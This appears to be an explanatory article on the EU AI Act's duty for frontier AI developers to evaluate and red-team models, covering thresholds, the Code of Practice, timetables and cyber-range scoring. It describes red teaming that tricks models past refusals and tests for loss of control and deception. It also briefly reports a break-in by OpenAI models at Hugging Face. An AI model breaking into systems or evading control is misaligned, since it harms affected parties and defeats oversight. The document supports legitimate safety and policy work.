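# Pre-deployment evaluation and red teaming as a legal duty for frontier AI developers

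## The legal duty and the companies that owe it

Pre-deployment evaluation is the testing a developer does before releasing an AI model, to find out what harm the model could do and whether its protections work. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to do this testing since 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

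A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. It is a large neural network trained on huge quantities of text, code and images, and it can write, program, answer questions and, with the right tools, carry out long tasks on a computer. "Frontier" is an industry term, and the legal category, "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", overlaps with it but does not match it exactly.

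Developers test such models in two ways. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. Testers remove whatever holds the model back, give it tools and time, and set it a task such as finding an exploitable flaw in a program or correcting a faulty laboratory protocol. Red teaming, called adversarial testing in the Act, checks whether the model's defences hold. Testers try to trick the model into giving help that it ought to refuse, or into behaving in ways its developer meant to rule out. A model may be able to plan a cyberattack but refuse every request for one, or it may be easy to trick but unable to provide any dangerous help. A developer therefore needs both results to judge how much harm a release might do.

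### What Article 55 orders

Paragraph (1)(a) of *Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, obliges a provider to perform "model evaluation in accordance with standardised protocols and tools" that reflect the state of the art, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing", to find and reduce systemic risks. Nearly every phrase of this requirement leaves something unspecified.

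The Act does not define "model evaluation", but the duty clearly applies to the model rather than the product around it. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions about the Act, a model becomes an "AI system" only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. So a company that sells its bare model to other businesses cannot meet the duty by testing only its own consumer chatbot. Some important safeguards, though, are outside the model itself, such as filters that screen requests and answers. The reference to mitigation at the end of the sentence probably means that these must be tested too, because a provider can hardly claim that a filter has reduced a risk if nobody has tried to get past it.

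Frontier AI has no settled test standards like those car makers have for crash tests, and Article 55(2) refers to a European harmonised standard only as a future one. Until that standard exists, "standardised protocols and tools" can reasonably be read to require only a fixed, written procedure, so that another team could repeat the test and compare the results.

That procedure must be one "reflecting the state of the art", so a test that was good enough in August 2025 may fall short a year later, without any change in the law, because researchers have found a better one.

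In paragraph (1)(a), "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" follows the word "including", so red teaming is a compulsory part of the evaluation but does not replace the rest of it. A provider that red-teams its own model thoroughly but keeps no record has still broken the rule. The paragraph does not require the provider to use outside testers.

Article 55 limits the duty to "identifying and mitigating systemic risks". Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, with a significant effect on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale along the chain of companies that build on the model. The European Commission describes systemic risks more simply as risks of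 large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from others with an equivalent impact. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the Commission's examples: incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, models that escape human control, attacks on computer systems, the harmful manipulation of people, and damage to fundamental rights. Article 55 therefore doesn't cover a red team's finding that a model can be made to swear, but if the team gets a working recipe for a nerve agent, the provider must act on it.

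Paragraph (1)(b) is wider. It requires the provider to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, whether they stem from the model's development, its placing on the market (when the provider first makes it available in the EU) or its use. It does not prescribe a method. A provider might assess a risk by modelling how an attacker would work, studying past incidents or asking experts, and might reduce it through measures unrelated to the model's behaviour, such as restricting who gets access. Evaluation under (1)(a) is the only form of evidence a provider cannot omit. The remaining two duties in paragraph (1) cover the reporting of serious incidents and the cybersecurity of the model and its physical infrastructure.

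### Which models cross the line

The duty falls on the "provider". The definition in Article 3(3), quoted in Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*, covers any person, company or public body that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market, "whether for payment or free of charge". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers outside the EU also owe the duty once they make a model available inside it through a programming interface, a download, a cloud service or an application. A business that modifies or fine-tunes someone else's model does not automatically become the provider of a new one.

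A model belongs in the systemic-risk category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* explains as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes a model has such capabilities once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetical steps, such as one multiplication). That is a hundred times the 10^23 that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, uses as its threshold for a general-purpose model of any kind. Training computation is commonly approximated as six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the network) for each token (a word or fragment of a word) in the training text. On that basis, a model with 100 billion parameters reaches 10^25 after about 17 trillion tokens.

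A provider whose model meets the condition must notify the Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model meets it or the provider learns that it will (Hannes Snellman, *Chapter V*). Companies plan how much computing a large training run will use before it starts, so the two weeks can begin well before there is a finished model to test.

A provider can challenge the presumption by submitting arguments with its notification that the model, despite its high capabilities, presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission then decides whether the provider has made its case (EY, 2025). The burden of proof is on the provider. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the case must rest on what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

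The Commission can also designate a model as belonging to the category, on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from its scientific panel of independent experts, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the models above. This covers dangerous models that stay under the threshold and models whose providers failed to notify. The criteria include the size and quality of the training data, the number of business and end users, the kinds of input and output, and the model's autonomy and access to tools. According to the recital that Hannes Snellman reproduces, a provider may later ask the Commission to reassess the designation if it can give reasons.

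A weakness of the threshold is that it stays fixed at 10^25, while the law targets "the most advanced models", a group that changes every few months. This matters because the Code of Practice, the voluntary document that spells out Article 55 in detail, places heavy demands on companies above the threshold. In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 16 of the 18 commitments applied only to providers of models with systemic risk. Obligations that heavy may suit a handful of very large laboratories, but they make less sense for a firm whose model passed 10^25 only because computing had become cheap, and which is by then some way behind the leaders.

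Even so, a compute threshold lets a company know in advance whether it will cross it, and any replacement would need to preserve that advantage. If the category depended on measured capability alone, someone would have to evaluate a model to find out whether the law required evaluating it, and a poor result might reflect a half-hearted test as easily as a harmless model. The threshold can also miss capable models, because it does not count the computing a model uses when it answers, which can raise its abilities considerably after training. The Commission can remedy this by designating such models, but only if it learns of them in time.

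Under Article 51(3), the Commission must amend the threshold by delegated act, without a new law, when that is necessary to reflect the state of the art. It had not done so by 27 July 2026, when the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51* still had a threshold of 10^25 and marked no amendment. For now, a company with a large but unremarkable model has only the rebuttal route.

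The provider initially counts the operations itself. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports an open letter in which three civil-society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, object that the most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, including those about compute use.

A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, for anyone to download and run still owes the duty. The Act's exception for free and open-source models covers only paperwork. The table in Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists the exception for technical documentation and for the information given to companies that build on the model, but not for model evaluation. Even the paperwork exception lapses once a model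 falls into the systemic-risk category, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The likely reason is that a dangerous capability is just as dangerous in a free model, and a developer cannot recall weights that thousands of people have already copied.

It is harder to say whether the duty covers models that never leave the company. A model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own system and makes that system available or puts it into service. There is an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to serving customers and do not affect people's rights, but the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), citing Recital 97, says the exception does not cover models with systemic risk. However, the Act's own definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for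 research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that companies cannot assume that in-house models are out of scope. She starts from OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 break-in by its models at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A research model for internal use only had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. Her argument seems strong for a model that a company runs daily in its business but weaker for one that is still an experiment. The question remains open because a recital helps courts interpret a law but does not bind as an article does.

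### The Code and who signed it

Article 55 gives companies little detail about what would satisfy the Commission. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, is meant to provide that detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last concerns Article 55. From here on, "the Code" means that chapter.

The Code is voluntary, but the statutory duty applies whether or not a provider signs it. Under Article 55(2), a provider may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard appears. A provider that follows neither must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission and the AI Board, a body of representatives of the member states, have confirmed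 that the Code is adequate for this purpose, and signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. The Commission will probably compare a non-signatory's alternative with the Code, since it has already found the Code adequate.

Kroet (2025) counted about 26 companies among the first to sign. In September 2026, the European Commission's list had 21 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and many smaller ones such as Aleph Alpha and Pleias. A company can sign without owing the duty in Article 55, because the same signature covers the chapters for all general-purpose models, and the Commission says the safety chapter is relevant to only a small number of providers.

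xAI signed only the Code's safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainties and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). The second complaint has some basis, because the Code is far more specific than Article 55(1)(a). But any document that turned "state of the art" into instructions would be more specific, and Meta was free to propose its own. The large Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, are also absent from the list of signatories.

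### When the duty began

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. A provider that skipped its evaluations during the first year was breaking the law, but the Commission could not yet fine it. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month.

Under Article 111(3), providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The deadline depends on when each model came to market, so a developer that released one model in July 2025 and its successor that September had to comply immediately for the successor but has until 2 August 2027 for the earlier model.

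The EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026. The amendment postponed the main deadlines for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not postpone the duty to evaluate frontier models, although some people have loosely described the whole Act as on hold. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes the Act's core requirements as unchanged, and Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*, written after the amendment took effect, still gives 2 August 2027 as the deadline for older general-purpose models.

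## When testing must happen and what "state of the art" requires

Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models but sets no date. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), they must do so in particular before a model first reaches the market. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines, which the research organisation METR quotes in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), go further by requiring providers to assess and reduce systemic risks continuously over a model's whole lifecycle. This starts with the large pre-training run, in which a model first learns from a huge body of data. On this view, a company that tested only in the last month before release would fall short, however good its tests were.

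### Two levels of testing

The Code sets a schedule for this continuous duty. Under Measure 1.2 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories commit to running lighter tests throughout a model's life and a full assessment at least once, before release.

A company runs the lighter tests at trigger points that it sets in advance in its Safety and Security Framework, the document describing how it manages systemic risk. It can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, who has access to the model, how much computing the model uses to answer, or which tools are available to it. The tests can be automated and need not meet the Code's quality rules for full evaluations.

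In METR's example framework, an imaginary developer tests its model at every doubling of effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods), after each phase of post-training, and before it gives new teams access, adds tools or lets the model run significant internal operations. The additional triggers are useful because a doubling rule alone leaves a large gap at the end of training. In a run that finishes at 4 × 10^25 operations, the second-to-last doubling trigger comes at 2 × 10^25, so half of the training takes place between the last two tests.

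If a lighter test gives a worrying result, the company must test more broadly or deeply, or go straight to a full assessment. It may also have to stop training, since under Measure 4.2 a signatory continues developing a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. But each company chooses its own trigger points, and the Code sets no minimum number of them. The company must justify its choice, and the AI Office can read the justification.

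A full assessment has four steps. The company identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one (this step includes the thorough model evaluations), and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again from the first step. It can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that still applies to the model.

### A worked timetable

Suppose a company that has signed the Code plans to release Heron, its first model above the threshold, on 7 June 2027. On 11 January it approves a training run of 4 × 10^25 operations. It now knows that Heron will exceed the threshold, so the notification period in the European Commission's *Article 52* starts. The table uses the latest possible date for each deadline and ignores public holidays.

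| Date in 2027 | Step | Source of the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Company approves the training run | None |
| 25 January | Company notifies the Commission | Article 52(1): two weeks |
| 22 February | Company confirms its Framework | Measure 1.1: four weeks after notification |
| 1 March | AI Office has access to the Framework | Measure 1.4: five business days |
| 26 April to 21 May | Company runs the full evaluations | Appendix 3.4: 20 business days |
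| 7 June | Heron goes on the market and the Model Report is due | Measure 7.7 |
| 28 June | Full Model Report is due if the company may delay it | Measure 7.7: 15 business days |
| 7 December | Updated Model Report is due | Measure 7.6: six months |

A Framework is "confirmed" once it has passed the company's own approval procedure. The Code also requires confirmation at least two weeks before release. For Heron that would be 24 May, so the earlier February deadline applies. The two-week rule sets the deadline only when release comes less than six weeks after notification. If the company had notified on 25 January and released on 1 March, it would have had to confirm its Framework by 15 February.

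The 20 business days are for designing or adapting an evaluation, debugging it, running it and analysing the results. The Code gives the figure as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods, so a company could defend a shorter period for a simple test it had used before. Different teams can work in parallel, so testing for both cyberattack and biological weapons risks need not take 40 days. Heron's schedule leaves only two weeks between the end of testing and release. If the results are bad, the company will need new safeguards and a second round of assessment, and will almost certainly miss its release date.

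The extra 15 business days apply only to the report, so testing must still come before release. A company gets the extra time only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith, and it must submit an interim report without delay. The interim report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and how the model changes the wider risk landscape, but it need not contain the evaluation results. The public could therefore be using Heron for three weeks before the regulator sees its test results. Even when a company submits the full report before release, the Code does not make it wait for the AI Office's review. The company releases its model on its own judgement, unlike a drug maker, which needs a licence first.

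### What forces a new assessment

After release, a company must update the Model Report, and redo the assessment behind it, once it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for acceptable risk. Measure 7.6 gives examples of what could do so. The model may have gained abilities through further training, new tools or more computing power at the time of use. People may be using it in new ways. A serious incident or near miss may have occurred with this model or a similar one, so an accident at a competitor can require a company to redo its own assessment. Researchers may also have found better ways of testing, or shown that the original tests poorly reflected real conditions.

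If the company changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before the changed version reaches the market. For example, if in September 2027 Heron's developer wanted to let the model control a web browser, and this materially changed what Heron could do, the developer would have to finish the assessment first. For events the company did not plan, the Code allows "a reasonable amount of time", which is much harder to enforce.

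The six-monthly update is a backstop for when a company notices no reason to update sooner. It covers only a signatory's most capable models on the market. It is not required if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every risk. A company that releases a new leading model every few months may therefore rarely have to make a purely periodic update.

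### The exemption for similarly safe models

The "similarly safe or safer" rule in Appendix 2 lets a company rely on work it has already done. If Heron passes its full assessment and the company then makes a smaller, cheaper copy, there is little point in having outside experts repeat every biological test on the copy. If the copy qualifies for a given risk, the company can skip independent external evaluation of that risk before and after release. If it qualifies for every risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates.

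The company first needs a safe reference model to compare with. This can be a model that has completed the full assessment and whose Model Report the AI Office has received, or any model that was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. The company must also know the reference model well, which the Code assumes if the company built it. Finally, the company must have no reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

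The new model must then meet three conditions:

1. The company foresees no materially different way in which the risk could come about.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) for general ability and for the risk in question. The Code disregards a negligible margin of error and minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
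3. The company knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could reasonably be expected to increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has grown.

A company could abuse these conditions in several ways. For the second, it could choose benchmarks so easy that both models score 98% despite a real gap between them. But the Code requires state-of-the-art benchmarks, and a benchmark on which every leading model scores near the maximum hardly qualifies. The third condition depends partly on known differences, so a company could meet it more easily by looking less carefully. A company could also use a reference model from before July 2025, which may never have had a full assessment, though such a model is now too weak to cover a new frontier release.

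A company might also compare each new model with the one before it and claim a "minor" gain each time. Ten gains of 3% add up to an increase of about a third. The better reading of Appendix 2 forbids this, though the drafters could have said so explicitly. A reference model released since July 2025 must itself have completed the full assessment, and a model that skipped outside testing arguably has not. If a reference model later turns out to be unsafe, the company has six months to find another one or carry out the work it skipped.

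### What counts as state of the art

The Act does not define "state of the art", but the glossary in the European Commission's text of the Code does so for signatories. It defines the term as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which "goes beyond best practice". "Best practice" is what providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risks at a given time. "Appropriate" means suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something newer still.

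Whether a method is "appropriate" therefore depends on what it achieves, and a modest method can sometimes be enough. But in the Code's opening recitals, signatories accept that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. For model evaluations in a full assessment, Measure 3.2 always requires at least the state of the art.

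A company cannot defend itself simply by showing that it tested as its competitors did. If every large developer relies on the same weak test, that test may well be best practice, but all of them still fall short of the requirement. When they all adopt a better test, it becomes best practice and the requirement rises above it.

### Why the law names a moving standard

A fixed list of tests would go out of date quickly, although it would be easier to follow. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, an external study for the Commission's research service, Vanschoren (2025) expects static safety benchmarks to become obsolete as models advance and suggests that the authorities revise them every six months. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) point out in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* that test questions also become more likely over time to end up in the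 training data for new models, which makes the scores less reliable.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems on which developers long competed for the top score, shows that a respected test can become unreliable. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had flawed test cases that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That share does not apply to the whole set, because OpenAI chose problems that models often failed to solve. The audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training.

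Faulty test cases make a model look worse at programming than it is, while problems it has already seen make it look better. Underestimating a model is more dangerous in a safety evaluation, because it can hide an ability that should have triggered stronger safeguards. If the AI Act had named SWE-bench Verified as a compulsory test in 2024, companies would now have to keep running it until the EU changed the law.

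Because the standard moves, a company that risks a fine may not know in advance whether its tests are good enough, and the Commission may struggle to prove that they were not. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) left out key performance indicators, stated that the final version was not expected to include them, and sharpened the reporting commitments instead. METR modelled its example framework mainly on the Code but states that it does not believe the framework is state of the art. If a specialist organisation that follows the Code's headings does not claim to meet the standard, a smaller company will find it hard to be confident that it does.

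The usual reply is that law often works this way. The EU's data protection rules, for example, already require companies to take account of the state of the art when they secure personal data. The Code also has firmer requirements that an inspector can check, such as the 20 business days, and signatories must be able to justify their choice of method if the AI Office asks. This reply seems right for clear violations but weak for close cases. A company that ran one outdated benchmark and called it an evaluation would have no defence. But if two competent teams disagreed about whether a method published last month had become part of the state of the art, they could not settle it from the text of the Code, and the Commission would be unwise to begin enforcement with such a case.

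A harmonised European standard could narrow the gap. In 2024 Paskov and colleagues found that no standards existed for evaluating general-purpose models. They proposed that a permanent taskforce of independent researchers, housed in one of the bodies the Act creates, write standards and keep them up to date. They warned that rigid standards might hold back a young field and even do harm. The final Code adopts three of the four qualities they wanted standards to protect: results should be accurate within the test, carry over to the real world, and be reproducible by others. It leaves out portability, the ability of another organisation to easily run the same evaluation on its own equipment.

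In 2025 Vanschoren still found a lack of common standards and open frameworks. Shared tools such as Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open software for running evaluations, make tests easier to repeat, but they don't determine which tests a company must run or how well a model may do. One route to a formal standard already exists through CEN, a European standards body with a permanent seat on the Act's Advisory Forum. CEN also cooperates with the International Organization for Standardization, so work in Brussels could feed into a worldwide standard.

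### Models used inside the company

Companies often use a model internally long before they sell it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release. It also cites a May 2026 METR report, which found that the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones on average. If the law applied only from release, it would not cover a company's strongest model during that time, when the model might be helping to build its successor.

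The continuous duty in the Commission's guidelines already covers the months before release for a model that a company plans to market. It is less clear whether the Act covers a model that the company never sells. The Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the market. The phrase "putting into service" expressly includes a company's own use in the EU, but it applies only to AI systems. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* gives the narrow reading, that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market.

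Pistillo offers two ways around this. The first is to interpret "placing on the market" as covering any supply for use in a business, including the provider's own, though he admits that this would erase most of the difference between the two phrases. He finds the second more persuasive. Engineers usually connect a model to tools, data and computing, which turns it into an AI system. When the company puts that system into service for its own staff, Recital 97 treats the model inside as placed on the market, and the duties for models follow. Pistillo would exempt only models and systems developed and used solely for scientific research, and testing before internal deployment.

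The Commission partly supports him. According to Freshfields, the Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include using it for internal processes. Even if the exception for purely internal processes applied to models with systemic risk, it probably wouldn't cover a model that writes much of the code for a company's commercial products, though it might cover one that a small research team uses to try out ideas. "Own use" counts only in the Union, so a company that used a model only in its California offices would have a much better argument that the Act does not apply.

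The Code covers internal use more plainly. Under Measure 4.2, signatories proceed with the development, marketing "and/or the use of the model" only if they judge the risks acceptable, and the glossary defines use as including use by the signatory itself. Wider access inside the company can also be a trigger point for testing. But the Code requires every model to have had a full assessment only by the time it is placed on the market, so a model in internal use may get only the lighter tests, unless their results call for more. The Code is also voluntary, so it cannot extend the Act to models the Act does not cover.

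In July 2026 OpenAI, which has signed the Code, described pausing the internal deployment of a long-horizon model, meant to work on its own for long stretches. On Pistillo's reading, such a model may already count as placed on the market, in which case the company owes the full statutory duty. On the narrow reading, the Act lets the company decide whether to pause, and only its promise under Measure 4.2 restricts the model's use.

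## How a capability evaluation is designed, run and scored

A capability evaluation starts with a harm that a model might help to cause. Testers work out how the model could contribute to that harm and which ability it would need. They give the model tasks that require this ability, measure how well people do on the same tasks, and compare the model's score with a limit that the company set in advance. The process ends with a decision about releasing the model. Article 55 requires the evaluation but does not specify these steps, which come from the Code and from evaluators' own practice.

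### The four risks that signatories always assess

Signatories identify the systemic risks of each model themselves, but under Measure 2.1 of the European Commission's text of the Code, they must include four "specified" risks. They can choose how to test for each one. The methods include question sets, practical tasks, simulations, red teaming and human uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a task with a model's help. The table pairs each risk with the kind of test that suits it best.

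| Risk | What it covers | Main type of test |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | A model makes attacks or accidents easier to cause, or more harmful | Expert-level question sets, then uplift studies |
| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Long tasks that the model does alone, with checks for deception |
| Cyber offence | A model enables large, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure | Hacking challenges and simulated networks |
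| Harmful manipulation | A model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers | Experiments that measure people's views before and after they talk to the model |

Manipulation is probably the hardest of these to test realistically. The Code's definition focuses on influence that people cannot reasonably detect, but volunteers usually know they are in an experiment. Such an experiment can measure how much one conversation shifts opinions, but not how millions of conversations would affect an election.

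Thorough tests are expensive, so Vanschoren's study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre recommends a tiered strategy in which only some models go on to the more rigorous safety evaluations.

### From a scenario to a set of tasks

Suppose the developer of Heron, the imaginary model due for release on 7 June 2027, is testing it for cyber offence. The Code requires the developer to write risk scenarios, which describe how a harm might occur. In one, a small criminal group without an experienced hacker buys a stolen password that lets it into a hospital company's network. The group wants the patient database, which sits on a protected machine several steps away. To reach it, the group must map the network, find vulnerable machines, steal more passwords and move from one machine to the next.

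The developer then asks what stops such a group today. Its members can already read about each technique online, so even a careful test of what Heron knows about hacking would reveal little about how much it could help them. They lack someone who can carry out dozens of steps in the right order and recover when one fails, so the developer tests whether Heron can do this.

Testers can't let Heron attack a real hospital, so they need tasks that stand in for the attack. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden flag. Even the expert-level challenges test skills in isolation, so the institute also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the model must chain many steps together. Testers have to keep making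 their tasks harder as models improve. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025, and a year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

A score on such tasks means little without a human baseline, which measures how people do on the same tasks. If Heron solves 14 of 20 tasks, that is alarming if each would take a specialist a week, but unremarkable if a student could do each in ten minutes. Baselines are often weak, though. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute timed human experts on over a third of the tasks in its narrower cyber suite and used estimates for the rest. It had only a few human timings for the six longest tasks, which matter most for the strongest models. *Position* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) calls for more rigorous and transparent baselines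 and includes a checklist for reporting them.

The testers' choice of participants also matters. The time an expert takes to do a task shows how much skilled labour Heron could replace. To find out whether Heron would make the criminal group more dangerous, the testers would have to compare how people like the group's members perform with and without the model.

### Running the tests and scoring them

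The testers now write a protocol, turn it into code, run it and look for faults. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, sets out these stages for automated evaluations, in which software grades the model's responses, often with the help of another language model. Automatic grading is quick and treats every model alike, but someone still has to read a sample of the transcripts, because a broken tool or an unexpected refusal can cause a failure unrelated to the model's ability. The Code therefore requires signatories to fund both the engineering needed to find such faults and the work of drawing out the model's full ability.

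A model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so testers run each task several times. How they should combine the results depends on the scenario. A business that wants a dependable assistant cares about the average success rate, while a criminal group cares about the chance of succeeding at least once, because it can often try again after a failure. A model that succeeds in 30% of runs has an 83% chance of at least one success in five, if the runs are independent.

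Companies also score new models against older ones, which they must do to claim the exemption for similarly safe models. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, calls this a relative capability assessment. Any mistake in the older model's evaluation carries over to the new one's.

### What makes a result trustworthy

The Code requires evaluations in a full assessment to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Its glossary defines each term, and most of the practices it gives as examples resemble those that Paskov and colleagues, several of them at the research organisation RAND, suggested in 2024.

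Internal validity means that results are "as accurate as scientifically possible in the evaluation setting" and free of flaws in method that could undermine them. Paskov and colleagues suggest that testers specify their hypotheses, sample sizes and statistical tests, put questions in random order, and show that the test material was not in the model's training data. Sample size matters because scores vary by chance. In one experiment they cite, the same model, questions and prompting method gave noticeably different results across ten runs. With too few runs, testers can miss a dangerous ability or overstate a harmless one.

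A result has external validity if it can serve as a proxy for how the model behaves outside the test. The suggested practices for achieving this are to define the risk clearly, involve specialists in the design, make a strong effort to draw out the model's abilities, and document how the test differs from real conditions. Paskov and colleagues cite Meta's testing of Llama 3 as a failure of external validity. Meta measured how often the model complied with harmful requests but did not account for the removal of safeguards, which anyone with the downloaded weights can do cheaply through further training. The result was therefore a poor guide to the risk, even if it was accurate for the model as Meta shipped it.

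An evaluation is reproducible if the same data, code, techniques and conditions give consistent results, which lets others check them. Testers can help by recording all the test conditions, including the hardware and the random seed (the number that fixes a program's "random" choices), and by sharing data and code securely. Security matters because a published test for biological weapons capabilities could help people build such weapons. The Code therefore accepts secure release to the AI Office as evidence of reproducibility.

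Repeatability and realism can conflict. A fixed set of questions is easy to repeat but does not much resemble an attack, while a realistic network with human defenders behaves differently each time. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) organises its advice into design, implementation, execution and documentation stages, which at least helps evaluators address the conflict before they have spent their budget.

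None of this stops a company from running ten good tests and reporting only the three most flattering. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes that evaluators register their goals, design and plan before they start, and later explain any departure from them. Medicine adopted this practice because drug developers had often hidden evidence that their products did not work or caused harm. Two of the paper's ten authors work at the AI Office, but the protocol is a research proposal and the Code does not require registration. Adding it would take little effort, particularly for the choice of scoring rule.

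### A simulated attack on a company network

The AI Security Institute's cyber range, The Last Ones, resembles the scenario for Heron. The model starts with access to a simulated company network and has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. The attack's 32 steps are grouped into nine milestones (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026), so testers can give credit for partial progress. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the attack. It allowed each model up to 100 million tokens per run.

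In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May the institute reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10.

With so few runs, the true success rate could be far from the observed one. For 3 successes in 10, the 95% exact interval is about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were at the lower end, a model would succeed three or more times in only 2.5% of such tests. If it were at the upper end, the model would succeed three or fewer times in only 2.5% of them. For 6 successes in 10, the interval is about 26% to 88%.

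The two intervals overlap so much that these 20 runs do not prove that the newer checkpoint is better. If both checkpoints were equally good and nine of the 20 runs succeeded, chance alone would split the successes six to three, or more unevenly, about 37% of the time. The institute's second range, Cooling Tower, provides better evidence of a real improvement, because the newer checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and the older one could not complete it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* also describes the later version as much stronger than the early one, which was close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability.

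A single success in ten runs is enough to show that something is possible. Ten runs can also be enough to justify concern. Even if Mythos Preview's true success rate in April was only 7%, an attacker with ten independent tries would have had a roughly even chance of succeeding at least once. But ten runs are poor evidence of safety, because a model that fails all ten could still have a true success rate of up to 31%. Testers would need about a hundred runs to measure a rate near 50% to within ten percentage points.

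More runs would not make the range more like a real network. The range has no active defenders, and the model is not penalised for actions that would set off alarms. The institute concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it has access, but the institute cannot say how the model would fare against well-defended ones. That conclusion seems fair. The hospital company in Heron's scenario might be weakly or well defended, so Heron's developer would also want a range with defences.

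The results also show that a company that evaluated an early checkpoint and released a later one could badly underestimate its product's capabilities. The Code's definition of "model" includes the most advanced versions. A government institute ran these tests, so they do not show what Anthropic itself did to meet Article 55.

### A laboratory trial with novices

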